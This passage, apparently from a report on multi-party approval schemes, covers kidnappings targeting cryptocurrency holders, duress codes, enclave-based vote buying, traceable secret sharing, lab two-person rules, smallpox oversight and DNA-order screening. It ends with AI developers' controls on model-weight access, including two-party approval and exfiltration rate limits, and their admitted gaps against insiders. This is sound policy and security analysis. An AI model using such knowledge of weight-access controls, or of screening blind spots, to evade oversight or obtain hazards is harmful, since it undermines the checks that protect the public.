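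Protecting his own keys better would not have helped Balland, because the kidnappers used him to put pressure on someone else. Many later attackers threatened relatives in the same way. Boursorama's *Cryptomonnaies* describes the kidnapping of a rich cryptocurrency holder's father in Paris, and of a 74-year-old man whose captors wanted a ransom from his son. In another case, attackers held a magistrate and her mother for about 30 hours. The magistrate's partner had a senior job at a cryptocurrency company, according to Asianet Newsable's *France Emerges As Global Epicenter For Crypto Kidnappings* (2026). Comben reports that the analysis firm Chainalysis found relatives and acquaintances were the victims in more than 40% of French attacks, compared with 25% to 30% worldwide.

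### How many attacks there were

Counts of the French attacks differ because they include different crimes. The national organised-crime prosecutor counted 18 kidnappings linked to cryptocurrency in 2024 and 67 in 2025 (Doğansoy, 2026, *France : les « crypto-enlèvements » explosent, 135 faits recensés depuis 2023*). The Interior Ministry also includes extortion, threats and violent theft. CertiK (2026), which sells security services, counts only public cases it can verify.

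| Compiler | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised-crime prosecutor | Kidnappings in France | 67 | 47 by April 24 |
| Interior Ministry | Violence, threats and extortion in France | 45 in the first half | 77 in the first half, 90 by mid-August |
| CertiK | Verified public cases in France | 19 | 33 in the first half |
| CertiK | Verified public cases worldwide | 72 | 52 in the first half |

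The prosecutor's 67 is probably the best figure for 2025, since it can include cases that never reached the press. But CoinGeek's *Rise in wrench attacks tied to foreign networks* describes a police memo with a count of only about 40 kidnappings of cryptocurrency holders from July 2023 to the end of 2025. For 2026, the ministry's 90 covers the longest period and the widest range of crimes. The ministry's comparison with 2025 is doubtful, because the interior minister gave the figure of 45, but the ministry told Comben it had no statistics from before January 2026.

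All these counts miss attacks that victims kept to themselves. For *Investigating Wrench Attacks* (2024), Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues interviewed victims and experts who described 11 attacks. Victims had reported only two of them to the police. Some feared that a report would identify them as cryptocurrency owners and attract more attackers.

### Whether shared control protected anyone

Ordekian and colleagues also studied news reports of 105 attacks between 2014 and October 2023. The attackers succeeded in 70 and failed in 29, and the outcomes of the other six were unclear from the reports. Lopp (2025) reported in *How to Protect Yourself from a Wrench Attack* that about two-thirds of roughly 230 attacks succeeded. The two sets of attacks overlap heavily because Lopp's list supplied most of the news reports for the earlier study.

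Neither source compares victims who shared control of their money with victims who could move it alone. Both recommend multisignature wallets, which Lopp's company sells. Bitcoin Magazine's *Multisig Setup Saves Bitcoin Stack from Home Burglary* describes burglars who stole one man's signing device and recovery words but could not spend his bitcoin without his other keys. This is good evidence that multisignature wallets protect against theft, but little evidence that they protect against coercion, because the burglars threatened nobody.

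Shared control should at least stop a victim from handing over everything within minutes. But an attacker who hears that the victim needs a second signature may not believe it, or may take the victim hostage and contact the other keyholder. Lopp describes a man in New York who eventually escaped without giving up his assets, but whose captors kept torturing him for several weeks even though they weren't getting paid.

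A hostage can also lower the effective threshold. Suppose a couple, their adult daughter and two friends share a 3-of-5 wallet. Someone who kidnaps the daughter may get her approval and both parents', which is enough. Kidnapping one of five unrelated keyholders might yield only one approval. People tend to give spare keys to relatives and close friends, who are the easiest to coerce together.

The other keyholders may be right to pay a kidnapper who demands only money, but they should refuse one who demands a dangerous pathogen, even though the hostage may die. A scheme that depends on that refusal needs approvers who have thought about the choice beforehand and who preferably don't know the hostage.

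### Distance, secrecy and waiting

Putting keyholders in different countries forces an attacker to find accomplices in each one and act before the first victim's absence raises an alarm. It also limits what any one government can achieve by arresting keyholders. But the French police memo says that the organisers of kidnappings often live abroad and direct local recruiters, so borders may not stop a well-connected group. Attackers can also try to coerce a keyholder in any country by sending a video of a hostage.

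Keeping the approvers' names secret makes them harder to find, but a secret list could leak if whoever keeps it sells it. French attackers seem to have benefited from leaked records. A tax official passed on information about people's cryptocurrency holdings, and a breach at the tax-reporting company Waltio exposed about 50,000 users. Chainalysis's head of research told Comben that a data breach was "very likely" behind the French surge, although CertiK cautions that its own data cannot establish a cause. Secrecy also makes it harder to check that the approvers are independent, since one person could hold three of five anonymous keys without anyone noticing.

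Waiting periods have the best evidence, though it consists of two cases. Ordekian and colleagues found two victims who were forced to send money through an exchange with a 24-hour delay. Both flagged the transfer and stopped it. Delays probably work best against home invasions, which made up 20 of the 52 attacks that CertiK verified in the first half of 2026. Near La Rochelle, for example, three attackers beat a couple for nearly two hours until the man transferred about €8 million. With a one-day delay, they would have had to stay in the house or take a hostage to keep him from stopping the transfer.

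Some attackers would hold a keyholder until the delay ended. The magistrate's captors held her for more than a day, and kidnappers in Malaysia held a man for four days until his family paid. A week's delay might outlast most captors, but it could also prolong the captivity. During the delay, somebody must be able to cancel the request without the hostage's consent. The delay will deter attackers only if they know about it in advance.

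### Duress codes

A duress code lets a victim appear to comply while secretly raising an alarm. The approver has a normal code and an emergency code for her device. Both produce the same message on the screen, but the emergency code adds a hidden mark to the approval. When the gate detects the mark, it blocks the request and alerts someone, while still showing the request as pending.

A duress code deceives an attacker only while he can't see the result. A thief demanding cryptocurrency can check within minutes whether the money has arrived, so a duress code works better if every transfer has to wait. An attacker who knows that such codes exist can also demand both the real code and the duress code, and threaten to punish any trick. The approver then needs a second false code to give him, and the device must respond to it plausibly.

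When a keyholder uses a duress code, someone also has to block the request, find the victim and send help before the attacker discovers the deception. A national police force can do this at home, as it did for Balland. An international body such as ICANN could freeze the use of its key, but it could not order police in another country to rescue an officer, and without a rescue the code would protect everyone except the officer who used it.

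Five of the attacks in the study by Ordekian and colleagues involved corrupt police officers, in India, Ukraine and Nigeria. An approver whose attackers are police needs an alarm that goes to the gate and to people outside her country. Responders may stop taking alarms seriously if too many are false. If approvers enter codes 10,000 times a year and use the duress code by mistake once in 1,000, responders will get ten false alarms a year.

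### Paying for approvals with proof of delivery

An approver who takes a bribe has no reason to raise an alarm. But corrupt deals are risky because either party could withhold the promised approval or payment, and the other couldn't complain to a court.

*On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (Daian, Kell and colleagues, 2018) argued that secure hardware could remove this risk. Its example was a DAO, an organisation whose members vote through a blockchain. Some processors have a sealed area, called an enclave, which runs a program that even the computer's owner cannot read or change. The processor can sign a statement identifying the program.

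A member who wants to sell her vote gives such a program control of her voting key. The buyer checks the processor's statement, deposits his money and tells the program how to vote. The program signs the vote and releases the payment. Each side needs to trust only the hardware and the program. A "Dark DAO" is a secret cartel of voters organised this way. Other members see ordinary votes and cannot tell how many people have sold theirs. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023), in *DAO Decentralization*, built a working prototype for Ethereum.

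A briber could use the same method to buy approvals in a threshold scheme. The program might control the key for only one request, so the approver could handle all her other work honestly and attract no suspicion. The bargain depends on the enclave being secure, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such hardware. But the briber might accept that risk, since he would otherwise have to trust the approver to keep her word.

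A scheme can make this harder by keeping the approvers' credentials in its own equipment, as the root key's operator does. Kelkar, Babel and colleagues (2023) proposed another defence in *Complete Knowledge*, where a keyholder proves that she has unrestricted access to her key. Her promise to a briber is then worth less, because she could always break it.

### Votes that nobody can prove

*Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, 2005) describes a voting system that prevents voters from proving how they voted, even if they want to.

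At registration, each voter privately receives a long random number as her credential. The election authorities put an encrypted copy on the voter roll. To vote, she anonymously posts an encrypted ballot with her encrypted credential. If someone threatens her or offers to buy her vote, she gives him a made-up credential, and the system accepts ballots that use it. Before counting, the authorities shuffle the ballots and compare the credentials with the roll while both remain encrypted. They discard every ballot whose credential has no match. The coercer sees the system accept his ballot but cannot find out whether it was counted.

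A false credential works like a duress code that needs no rescuer, because the coercer never learns that the credential failed. The voter still needs some privacy when she registers and when she casts her real vote, and a kidnapper who holds her until the deadline can stop her from voting. An enclave could also defeat the system if it received the credential directly at registration, because a voter selling her vote would never know the real credential and so could not keep it and sell a false one.

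This protection is much weaker in a small group. In a national election, one vote is hidden among millions, but if a 5-of-5 scheme approves a request, everyone knows how all five voted. Under 3-of-5, a briber who has paid three approvers and still gets a refusal knows that at least one cheated him. He also doesn't need proof of individual votes if he promises to pay all of them once the action goes ahead. A kidnapper can set the same condition for releasing a hostage.

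### Tracing a keyholder who sells her share

A keyholder might sell her piece of a split key instead of a single approval. Goyal, Song and Srinivasan (2021), in *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, imagined a buyer who advertises for pieces and designs the sale so that nobody can prove who took part. They proposed a form of secret sharing that lets the key's owner identify a seller and produce evidence against her. Boneh, Partap and Rotem (2024), in *Traceable Secret Sharing*, made the method far more practical, with shares only twice as long as the secret.

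The root key section's 2-of-3 example, with the secret 7 and the line 7 + 3x (mod 11), gives a simplified idea of how tracing works. Suppose that one holder hides her share in a program and sells it. The buyer enters a second share, and the program combines the two and outputs the secret. An investigator who gets hold of the program can enter made-up shares instead:

| Share entered at x = 1 | Program's output (mod 11) |
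|---|---|
| 9 | 0 |
| 10 | 7 |

Adding 1 to the value entered at x = 1 raises the output by 7. If the hidden share is at x = h, the recovery formula gives a rise of h / (h − 1). That would be 2 for holder 2 and 3/2 for holder 3. Since 3/2 equals 7 mod 11, holder 3 sold her share. Testing holder 1 would require entering shares at a different x.

Tracing works only if fewer than k holders take part in the sale. If k of them cooperate, they can rebuild the secret and sell that instead of their shares, and no one can tell from the secret who sold it. Tracing also doesn't help against a keyholder who keeps her share but takes a bribe to approve a request.

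Goyal and colleagues assumed that the owner could take the evidence to court. Without a sovereign, a scheme could instead take deposits from its keyholders, as many blockchains do from validators, and keep the deposit of anyone caught selling. If the chance of tracing a seller is one in four, a deposit has to exceed $4 million to outweigh a $1 million bribe. That might deter a private keyholder, but hardly one whose government wanted her to sell and was willing to cover her loss.

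Tracing also cannot distinguish a keyholder who sold her share from one who gave it up to save her child. Punishing both would be unjust, but if the scheme excuses anyone who acted under threat, corrupt keyholders will claim they were threatened. France could investigate such a claim through its police, who made 223 arrests over attacks on cryptocurrency holders in just over seven months of 2026. A private scheme with members in many countries would have to ask their governments to investigate.

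### Naming approvers or hiding them

Publishing who approved each request discourages collusion, because an approver knows that others may ask her to explain a suspicious decision. It also lets a coercer learn whom to threaten and whether his last threat worked. Hiding the names protects approvers from violence but makes it safer for them to sell their approval.

One compromise is to publish the names after a delay, perhaps a year. A coercer then can't use the record to find the people considering a current request. If the same approvers serve for many years, the old records will identify them anyway, so the delay works best when approvers change often. Delayed publication also lets a briber lock up his payment until the names appear and use them as proof that the person he bribed approved the request. Any punishment for a wrongful approval would also be delayed until then.

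*Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* (Boneh and Komlo, 2022) describes a signature that hides its signers from the public but lets the holder of a tracing key identify them. An inspector with this key could investigate a suspicious approval without exposing anyone else. The inspector would become a target for bribes and threats, so inspectors from several countries might each hold a share of the key.

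Drawing approvers at random for each request could reduce the conflict further. Suppose a scheme publishes a pool of 50 people, secretly draws five for each request and needs three approvals. An attacker who controls five of the 50 has only about a 0.5% chance that at least three of them will be drawn, whereas controlling three members of a fixed panel of five would always be enough. Over 100 requests with newly drawn panels, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once rises to about 38%, so the scheme has to limit repeat requests.

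For catastrophic actions, a reasonable rule would be to name the approvers only if the action goes ahead. Anyone who approved the release of a pathogen would have to answer for it, while a coercer whose request failed could not tell who had resisted him. Publishing the names would give a successful briber proof that the keyholders he bribed had approved the action, but in a small group he hardly needs it because he can already make his payment depend on the outcome.

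## Smallpox stocks, dangerous pathogens and orders for synthetic DNA

Refusing to approve the release of a pathogen protects people only if nobody can obtain it another way. Warheads and cryptographic keys are kept under guard in known places, but microbes reproduce, and many dangerous ones live in the wild. Companies can now also make DNA to order, so a threshold scheme for pathogens has to cover both existing stocks and the means of making new ones.

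### Two people in the laboratory

In the autumn of 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, infecting 22 people and killing five. Investigators came to suspect Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an army laboratory in Maryland who had authorized access to the bacteria. He killed himself in 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to charge him. The Justice Department later concluded that he had acted alone. Its evidence included the long hours he had spent by himself in his laboratory at night shortly before the mailings.

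No court tested the case against Ivins, and some of his colleagues doubted it. In 2011 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the spores having come from a flask in his care, but said that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where they came from.

The investigation led people to ask whether anyone should work alone with such organisms. Military nuclear units already had a two-person rule, and some biologists worked under a version of it. Ippolito, Nisii and colleagues (2009), in *European Perspective of 2-Person Rule for Biosafety Level 4 Laboratories*, describe the biologists' version as requiring at least two people to be present during any biological work. Level 4 is the highest containment level, used for pathogens such as Ebola virus.

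The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) how to reduce the danger from insiders. The board's 2009 report, *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents*, advised against a national vetting programme like the one for nuclear weapons. The board found little evidence that such vetting could identify a dangerous insider, and feared that the burden would drive good scientists out of the field. It had also held a public meeting, attended by nearly 200 people, and recorded a "general lack of support for the two-person rule". Speakers from institutions that had tried the rule said it took a lot of resources, and small laboratories had too few people to apply it.

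In later guidance, NSABB said that the government should not mandate the two-person rule and that each institution should decide for itself after assessing the risks. *Biosafety Level-4 Laboratories in Europe* reports that American and European scientists who ran level 4 laboratories strongly opposed requiring two people at all times, whatever the procedure.

One objection is that the second person may not understand what the first is doing. Many clear liquids look alike, and a colleague from a different project may be unable to tell an approved experiment from an unapproved one. The rule can still help if the misuse takes many sessions. If an observer has a one in five chance of noticing something wrong in each session, she would fail to detect single-session misuse 80% of the time, but ten-session misuse only 11% of the time.

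The rule is therefore weakest against a brief theft, and that weakness matters more for pathogens than for nuclear missiles. NSABB pointed out that nuclear material exists in discrete quantities that inspectors can count, while someone can grow a large quantity of most dangerous organisms from a tiny sample.

The other objection is that the rule puts a second person in danger. If every hour in the laboratory carries some risk of infection, two people face twice the total risk of one. NSABB also warned that a scientist who felt she was inconveniencing her companion might work under more stress or time pressure, which can make the work more dangerous. But the board found a second person useful for some of the riskier tasks, such as handling animals, moving heavy equipment and training newcomers. This supports applying the rule to particular procedures, such as animal experiments, where a companion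 could save a life, rather than to routine work, where a companion adds needless risk.

According to Ippolito and colleagues, directors of the American biosafety level 4 laboratories preferred video monitoring to a second scientist in some situations (LeDuc, Anderson and colleagues, 2009, *Potential Impact of a 2-Person Security Rule*). Video monitoring avoids exposing a second person to the pathogen, and a specialist watching from outside might understand the work better than whoever was free to go in. If nobody watches the video live, however, the recording helps only after a theft has happened.

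The laboratory rule is also a weaker threshold than a launch vote. A missile crew cannot fire unless both officers turn their keys, but a scientist can carry out an experiment while the other person only watches. The second person can object or raise an alarm, but the work doesn't require her consent. Laboratories could get closer to a real 2-of-2 scheme by locking their most dangerous stocks in freezers that open only with two people's credentials. The second person would then need to know only whether anyone had approved the withdrawal, and both could leave before the infectious work began.

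### Two collections of smallpox virus

An international body comes closer to acting as an approver for the smallpox virus than for any other pathogen. Vaccination eradicated the disease in the 1970s, and only two places may keep the live virus, called variola: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and VECTOR, a Russian state laboratory in Koltsovo, Siberia. The World Health Organization (WHO) has reported to its member states that it inspects both for safety every two years.

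A scientist at either laboratory who wants to use the live virus also needs WHO's approval. According to WHO, an advisory committee set up in 1999 oversees all such research, the inspections and the distribution of the virus's DNA to other researchers. The committee's members come from every region of the world, and specialists in research, public health and regulation advise them, so the committee can understand experiments that a layperson might not.

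The committee does sometimes refuse proposals. At its October 2014 meeting, it learned that a scientific subcommittee had approved only extensions of existing projects over the previous year or so. The subcommittee had received one new proposal and had not approved it, according to WHO. This is only one refusal, but the root key's officers have not had occasion to refuse anything.

WHO can refuse permission for an experiment, but American and Russian authorities run the buildings, employ the scientists and guard the virus. If either government went ahead without approval, WHO could report the violation and other countries could protest, but nobody could physically stop the work. The arrangement resembles the Jupiter missile sites in Turkey, where the country that controlled the site could have overridden the other's refusal. It has probably lasted because each government wants inspectors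 in the other's laboratory, and because neither would gain much from an experiment that made it lose that access.

The scheme also covers only the virus stocks that people know about. In July 2014, workers clearing out a storage room near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s, and tests showed that some of the virus was still alive. The vials had sat outside the two approved collections for decades because no one had checked the room, not because anyone had hidden them to evade WHO's rule.

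Because a laboratory could in principle build the virus from its genetic code, WHO also limits who may hold or make variola DNA. Its advisory committee once proposed letting laboratories around the world work with pieces of up to 20% of the genome, which some researchers found controversial (Miller, *7 recommendations on smallpox*). WHO's recommendations now make 20% the most that any other laboratory may hold, and they forbid anyone to make the complete virus. But they have no legal force in a country unless it adopts them, and in 2015 WHO's advisers urged member states to change their laws accordingly.

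### The horsepox synthesis

WHO's rules cover variola but not its relatives. In January 2018 a team led by David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta in Canada, reported building horsepox virus from DNA bought from a commercial supplier. Horsepox is not known to be dangerous to people. The team wanted to investigate it as a possibly safer smallpox vaccine, because the first smallpox vaccines may have come from horses.

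Critics were alarmed because horsepox and smallpox belong to the same family of viruses. They feared that if vaccine researchers routinely made such viruses, many more laboratories would acquire skills that could also be used to recreate smallpox. The scientists replied that the work was still difficult and required advanced training, specialist knowledge and facilities that few people have.

No international body had to weigh the disputed risk and approve the work before it began. WHO's committee heard about it only after the team had done it, and had no power to veto it. Ordinary university and national safety rules govern how scientists handle a virus in the lab, but they don't require anyone to decide whether the world would be safer without a published demonstration.

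The decision to publish followed the same pattern. Two other journals reportedly rejected the paper before *PLOS ONE* accepted it. The *PLOS ONE* committee on risky research had judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. Publication required only one journal's approval, which is the 1-of-n arrangement behind the unilateralist's curse.

A threshold scheme for smallpox therefore has to define which related work it covers. It should cover enough that people can't develop most of the necessary skills without approval, but not so much that routine vaccine research has to go before a committee in Geneva. A reasonable compromise might be to require outside approval for building any complete virus closely related to smallpox, but not for studying its individual genes.

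### How a company screens an order

The horsepox team had to buy its DNA, so its supplier could have refused the order. A laboratory that wants a particular stretch of DNA usually sends the sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it back. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces concern about these orders to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus chemically. By the mid-2000s, private groups had written screening software that companies could use voluntarily.

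A company selling synthetic DNA first checks who is ordering, whether their institution exists and whether they have a plausible need for the material. US government guidance, ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, extends these checks to everyone who will receive DNA containing a "sequence of concern" (one linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin). It also calls for all parties to keep records of transfers of such material.

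Software then compares the requested sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Most orders match nothing and go straight into production. If a sequence matches, a person has to decide whether the resemblance is harmless and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. The company may then fill, delay or reject the order, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains.

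Reviewing matches is the expensive part of screening. In WNYC's *As Made-To-Order DNA Gets Cheaper, Keeping It Out Of The Wrong Hands*, biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall says that a near match takes up a highly paid employee's time, while the price of DNA keeps falling. Suppose a company receives a million orders a year, 1% of them produce a match, and each match takes an hour to review. The company would need about five full-time specialists, who would spend nearly all their time on orders from honest customers. A competitor that skipped the reviews would save their salaries and deliver faster.

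An order has to pass all of these checks, but a single company carries them out and loses the sale if it refuses. If that company is careless or corrupt, all the checks can fail together. In threshold scheme terms, each supplier is a single approver, and the requester chooses which supplier to ask.

### What SecureDNA's split key protects

One screening system, SecureDNA, uses a threshold, though not to grant permission. Biologists and cryptographers from several countries designed it, and a foundation of the same name launched it in late 2022, according to *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025). Companies can use it to screen an order without showing the order to anyone else or seeing the list of hazards. Both need protection because an order may contain a customer's trade secrets, and a list of the most worrying sequences could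 guide someone who wanted to do harm.

*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) describes a system in which several computers, called keyservers, each hold a share of a secret key. Together they turn a piece of an order into a code that nobody could calculate without the key. The hazard database contains codes made in the same way, so the system can compare codes instead of sequences. The company and the people running the database learn nothing about each other's data except how many pieces matched.

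The root key section's secret sharing example, with the key 7 and the shares 10, 2 and 5, can show roughly how this works. Suppose that keyservers 1 and 3 take part. Their shares are 10 and 5, and the recovery formula weights these to give 4 and 3, which add up to 7. Suppose also that the software has turned a piece of an order into the number 3. The calculation now uses powers, keeping the remainder after division by 23:

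| Step | Calculation | Result (mod 23) |
|---|---|---|
| The company disguises its number by squaring it | 3² | 9 |
| Keyserver 1 applies its part of the key | 9⁴ | 6 |
| Keyserver 3 applies its part of the key | 9³ | 16 |
| The company multiplies the two replies | 6 × 16 | 4 |
| The company removes the disguise | 4⁶ | 2 |
| Someone with the whole key | 3⁷ | 2 |

The company disguises its number by raising it to a randomly chosen power, here 2. The keyservers receive only 9, which could disguise any of ten numbers. The company then raises their result to the sixth power, which undoes the squaring because powers of these numbers repeat every 11 steps and 2 × 6 is 1 mod 11. This gives the company the right code, 2, without revealing the key. If the database also contains a 2, the piece of DNA matches a hazard.

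The keyservers therefore do not approve orders. They would do the same calculation for a vaccine ingredient as for part of a dangerous virus, because they cannot distinguish the two. If enough of them colluded, they could endanger the secrecy of the hazard list, but they could not authorize a customer to buy anything on it.

A laboratory with a legitimate reason to work with a listed hazard gets permission to order it through a signed exemption certificate, which *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* calls an exemption-list token. The biosafety officer at the laboratory's own institution usually issues the certificate, which names what the laboratory may order. When the laboratory attaches the certificate to an order, the system allows the matches that the certificate covers. The signature is the approval, and the threshold on the keyservers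 does not protect it.

The same analysis found weaknesses in how the system's computers verify one another's identity, though the researchers did not break the underlying cryptography. It proposed repairs, and a later version of the software included the main one.

### Adding a second approver

The exemption certificate is the natural place to require a second approver. The software could reject a certificate unless it carried two signatures, one from the laboratory's biosafety officer and one from somebody outside the institution, such as a national regulator or a biosafety officer at another university. The laboratory's officer knows the scientist and the project, while the outsider has less reason to please a scientist who brings in large grants.

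If either signer is often away, a panel would work better. Suppose, as before, that each approver wrongly approves 5% of bad requests and is unavailable for 10% of proper ones. Requiring any two of three officers to approve would let through about 0.7% of bad requests and block 2.8% of proper ones, compared with 5% and 10% for a single officer. Few laboratories need exemptions, so the panel would delay only a small fraction of orders.

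The cryptocurrency thefts suggest that the certificate should name the exact material, the recipient and an expiry date, so that nobody can collect signatures for a harmless project and use them for another. At least one of the two signers should also not rely on the applicant's summary of the project.

A company could add a second approver to its review of matches in the same way, by sending difficult cases to an outside reviewer. This would cost more, because matches are far more common than exemptions. It might also require the company to reveal a customer's order, which SecureDNA was designed to avoid.

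### What tests of screening found

Additional approvers would not help with an order that screening never flagged. In 2024 American researchers reported that most of the suppliers they tested had filled orders that proper screening should have stopped. The following year Wittmann and others reported in *Science* that screening software missed some protein sequences that AI tools had redesigned. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* notes that the software tests were run on computers and did not show that the designs would be dangerous. Before the paper appeared, the companies that make the software distributed patches that improved detection but did not make it perfect.

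The two results call for different remedies. A blind spot that every company shares is a common-cause failure, and better software can fix it. A supplier that screens carelessly needs to be inspected or to risk losing customers.

### The law in late 2026

Screening of synthetic DNA orders in the United States has been voluntary for most of its history. In June 2026, scientists, technologists and former White House officials signed GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which called for a legal duty to screen orders and keep records. According to ChinaTalk, its supporters included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

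On November 5 the White House issued a binding policy with a narrower reach. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy any synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. (The Nuclear Threat Initiative is an American non-profit that also works on biological threats.) The suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with approved software, report suspicious ones and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

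The policy gives several of a sovereign's jobs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that sets technical standards. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and test both the screening software and the suppliers. The previous rules relied largely on suppliers' word. The approved screeners will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, so a supplier can't just ignore a warning in order to keep a customer.

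A violator can lose funding immediately and be barred from federal grants for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against her whole institution. These penalties are serious for a university, so its administrators have a reason to watch their own laboratories. But they don't deter a company or individual who has never received a federal grant. NTI points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost of screening, and that a later administration could revise the policy.

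NIST may also struggle to do the work. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy called verified screening real progress but warned that NIST has much to do in a short time and that its funding is uncertain, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*.

Congress could extend the duty to every supplier. Both chambers have bipartisan bills. The House bill was still in committee at the start of September, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. The law NTI proposes would cover sales to both foreign and American customers.

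The European Union is also moving from voluntary screening towards a legal duty to screen. The European Commission proposed this duty in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, but it binds nobody until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes initiatives in the United Kingdom and New Zealand.

China matters at least as much, because about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are there, according to ChinaTalk. Its Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, regulates work with dangerous pathogens and biotechnology in general terms, but does not appear to set detailed requirements for screening orders, as the new American policy does. ChinaTalk argues that the United States and China should discuss screening in their talks on AI, and considers an agreement plausible because screening would cost AI developers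 little and neither country has a strong reason to oppose it.

### How many suppliers screen

Nobody seems to have a reliable current figure for how many suppliers screen their orders. Science|Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI* reported in 2023 that most companies did. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen, has long estimated that they have about 80% of the world's capacity for making genes. Because the estimate measures capacity rather than the number of companies, it could leave out many small ones.

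Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological security, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those caught a dangerous order, a randomly chosen supplier would stop it 72% of the time.

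A determined buyer would not choose a supplier at random, which is why Sentinel Bio also wants to make it hard to find out which suppliers are lax. Reporting rejected orders matters for the same reason. If a rejection leads to a call from the police, the buyer may not get to try a second company, but if it stays in one company's files, the buyer is no more likely to fail at the next company than at the first.

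### Suppliers and machines outside the gate

A supplier that doesn't screen orders makes every other supplier's refusal less useful, like the one country out of twenty that has no scheme in the opening section's example. Adding approvers at the suppliers that do screen would not change this.

Large customers can get some suppliers to screen orders even where no law requires it. A foreign company that wants to sell to American universities will need certification, and it may find it simpler to screen everyone than to run two systems. Hopkins suggests that access to the American market could spread screening around the world without a treaty. That would work on companies that want business from federally funded scientists, but a supplier that serves only its own region, or sells mainly on price and privacy, could do without that business.

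Benchtop synthesizers are harder to control because they make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, and no company sees the order. The American policy requires new machines to block any job that an approved screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for working offline. This gives the screener real power to approve or prevent a job. But the owner has plenty of time alone with the machine, so the control has to resist tampering, as the locks on nuclear weapons in Europe had to.

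Many older machines have no such control. Gronvall points out in 王's report that the policy covers only newly sold equipment, and that it encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines. Manufacturers could put more pressure on owners if they were the only suppliers of the machines' chemicals or repairs, by refusing to serve anyone who had not installed the screening software. But another company might start selling the same chemicals, and a government with its own programme could make them itself.

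Some routes to a dangerous pathogen don't involve ordering synthetic DNA. NSABB noted that most of the organisms on the American control list can be found in nature, with smallpox the main exception. Gronvall similarly notes that organisms can be altered without starting from DNA made from scratch. She supports screening but also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against an outbreak whether or not the pathogen came from a screened DNA order.

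## Two-party approval inside AI companies

Training an AI model produces its weights, the numbers that make it work. Anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere, without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. The weights of the most capable models exist only on computers that their developers own or rent, whereas a microbe can turn up in the wild or in a forgotten freezer. A company that keeps its weights secret is therefore better placed than a DNA supplier to control access by requiring approval. Some companies publish their weights, and after that no approval rule can control who runs the model.

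Four actions inside these companies could do great harm: copying the weights, changing the safeguards that block dangerous requests, starting a large training run, and releasing many autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step.

### A second person for access to the weights

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* describes a rule that more than one person must approve access to a model's weights. Anthropic announced the protections in May 2025, when it released its Claude Opus 4 model. Its policy required stronger protection for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction, and the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 was such a model.

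An employee who needs access to the weights must identify herself with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second party's approval when she makes the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited time. These rules avoid the weakness behind the Drift theft, in which an attacker collected signatures in advance and used them later.

Two-party authorization was one of more than 100 security controls that Anthropic announced that month. Another limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If the weights filled one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte per second, copying them would take more than 11 days, which would give security staff time to notice. Anthropic called its first limits preliminary and hoped to lower them until a thief was unlikely to finish before being detected. Such a limit could help staff catch a thief who had bypassed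 the approval step.

The approval rule works best against an attacker who takes over a single employee's account. Anthropic did not claim that its standard would stop "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have continuing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. That definition seems to cover everyone who would use the two-party procedure. A second approver still makes theft harder for such a person, but Anthropic did not promise that it would be hard enough. The company also said it still had to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls.

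### Security levels and release decisions

Developers often grade such protections by the attacker they should stop, an approach largely influenced by the American research institute RAND. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* set out five security levels, from stopping amateurs to withstanding the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework tied its recommended protections to these levels. Anthropic had discussed two-party control of weights in July 2023, before RAND's report.

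RAND researchers have since worked with the security company Irregular and others to list what remains to be done. The list, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), complements RAND's levels and draws on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts. Permission systems for AI agents ranked third in importance, methods for auditing AI companies seventh, and tamper-proof hardware for storing weights eighth. Some authors disclose that they work for firms that sell such services, but the experts probably would not have ranked these items so high if developers already had them in place.

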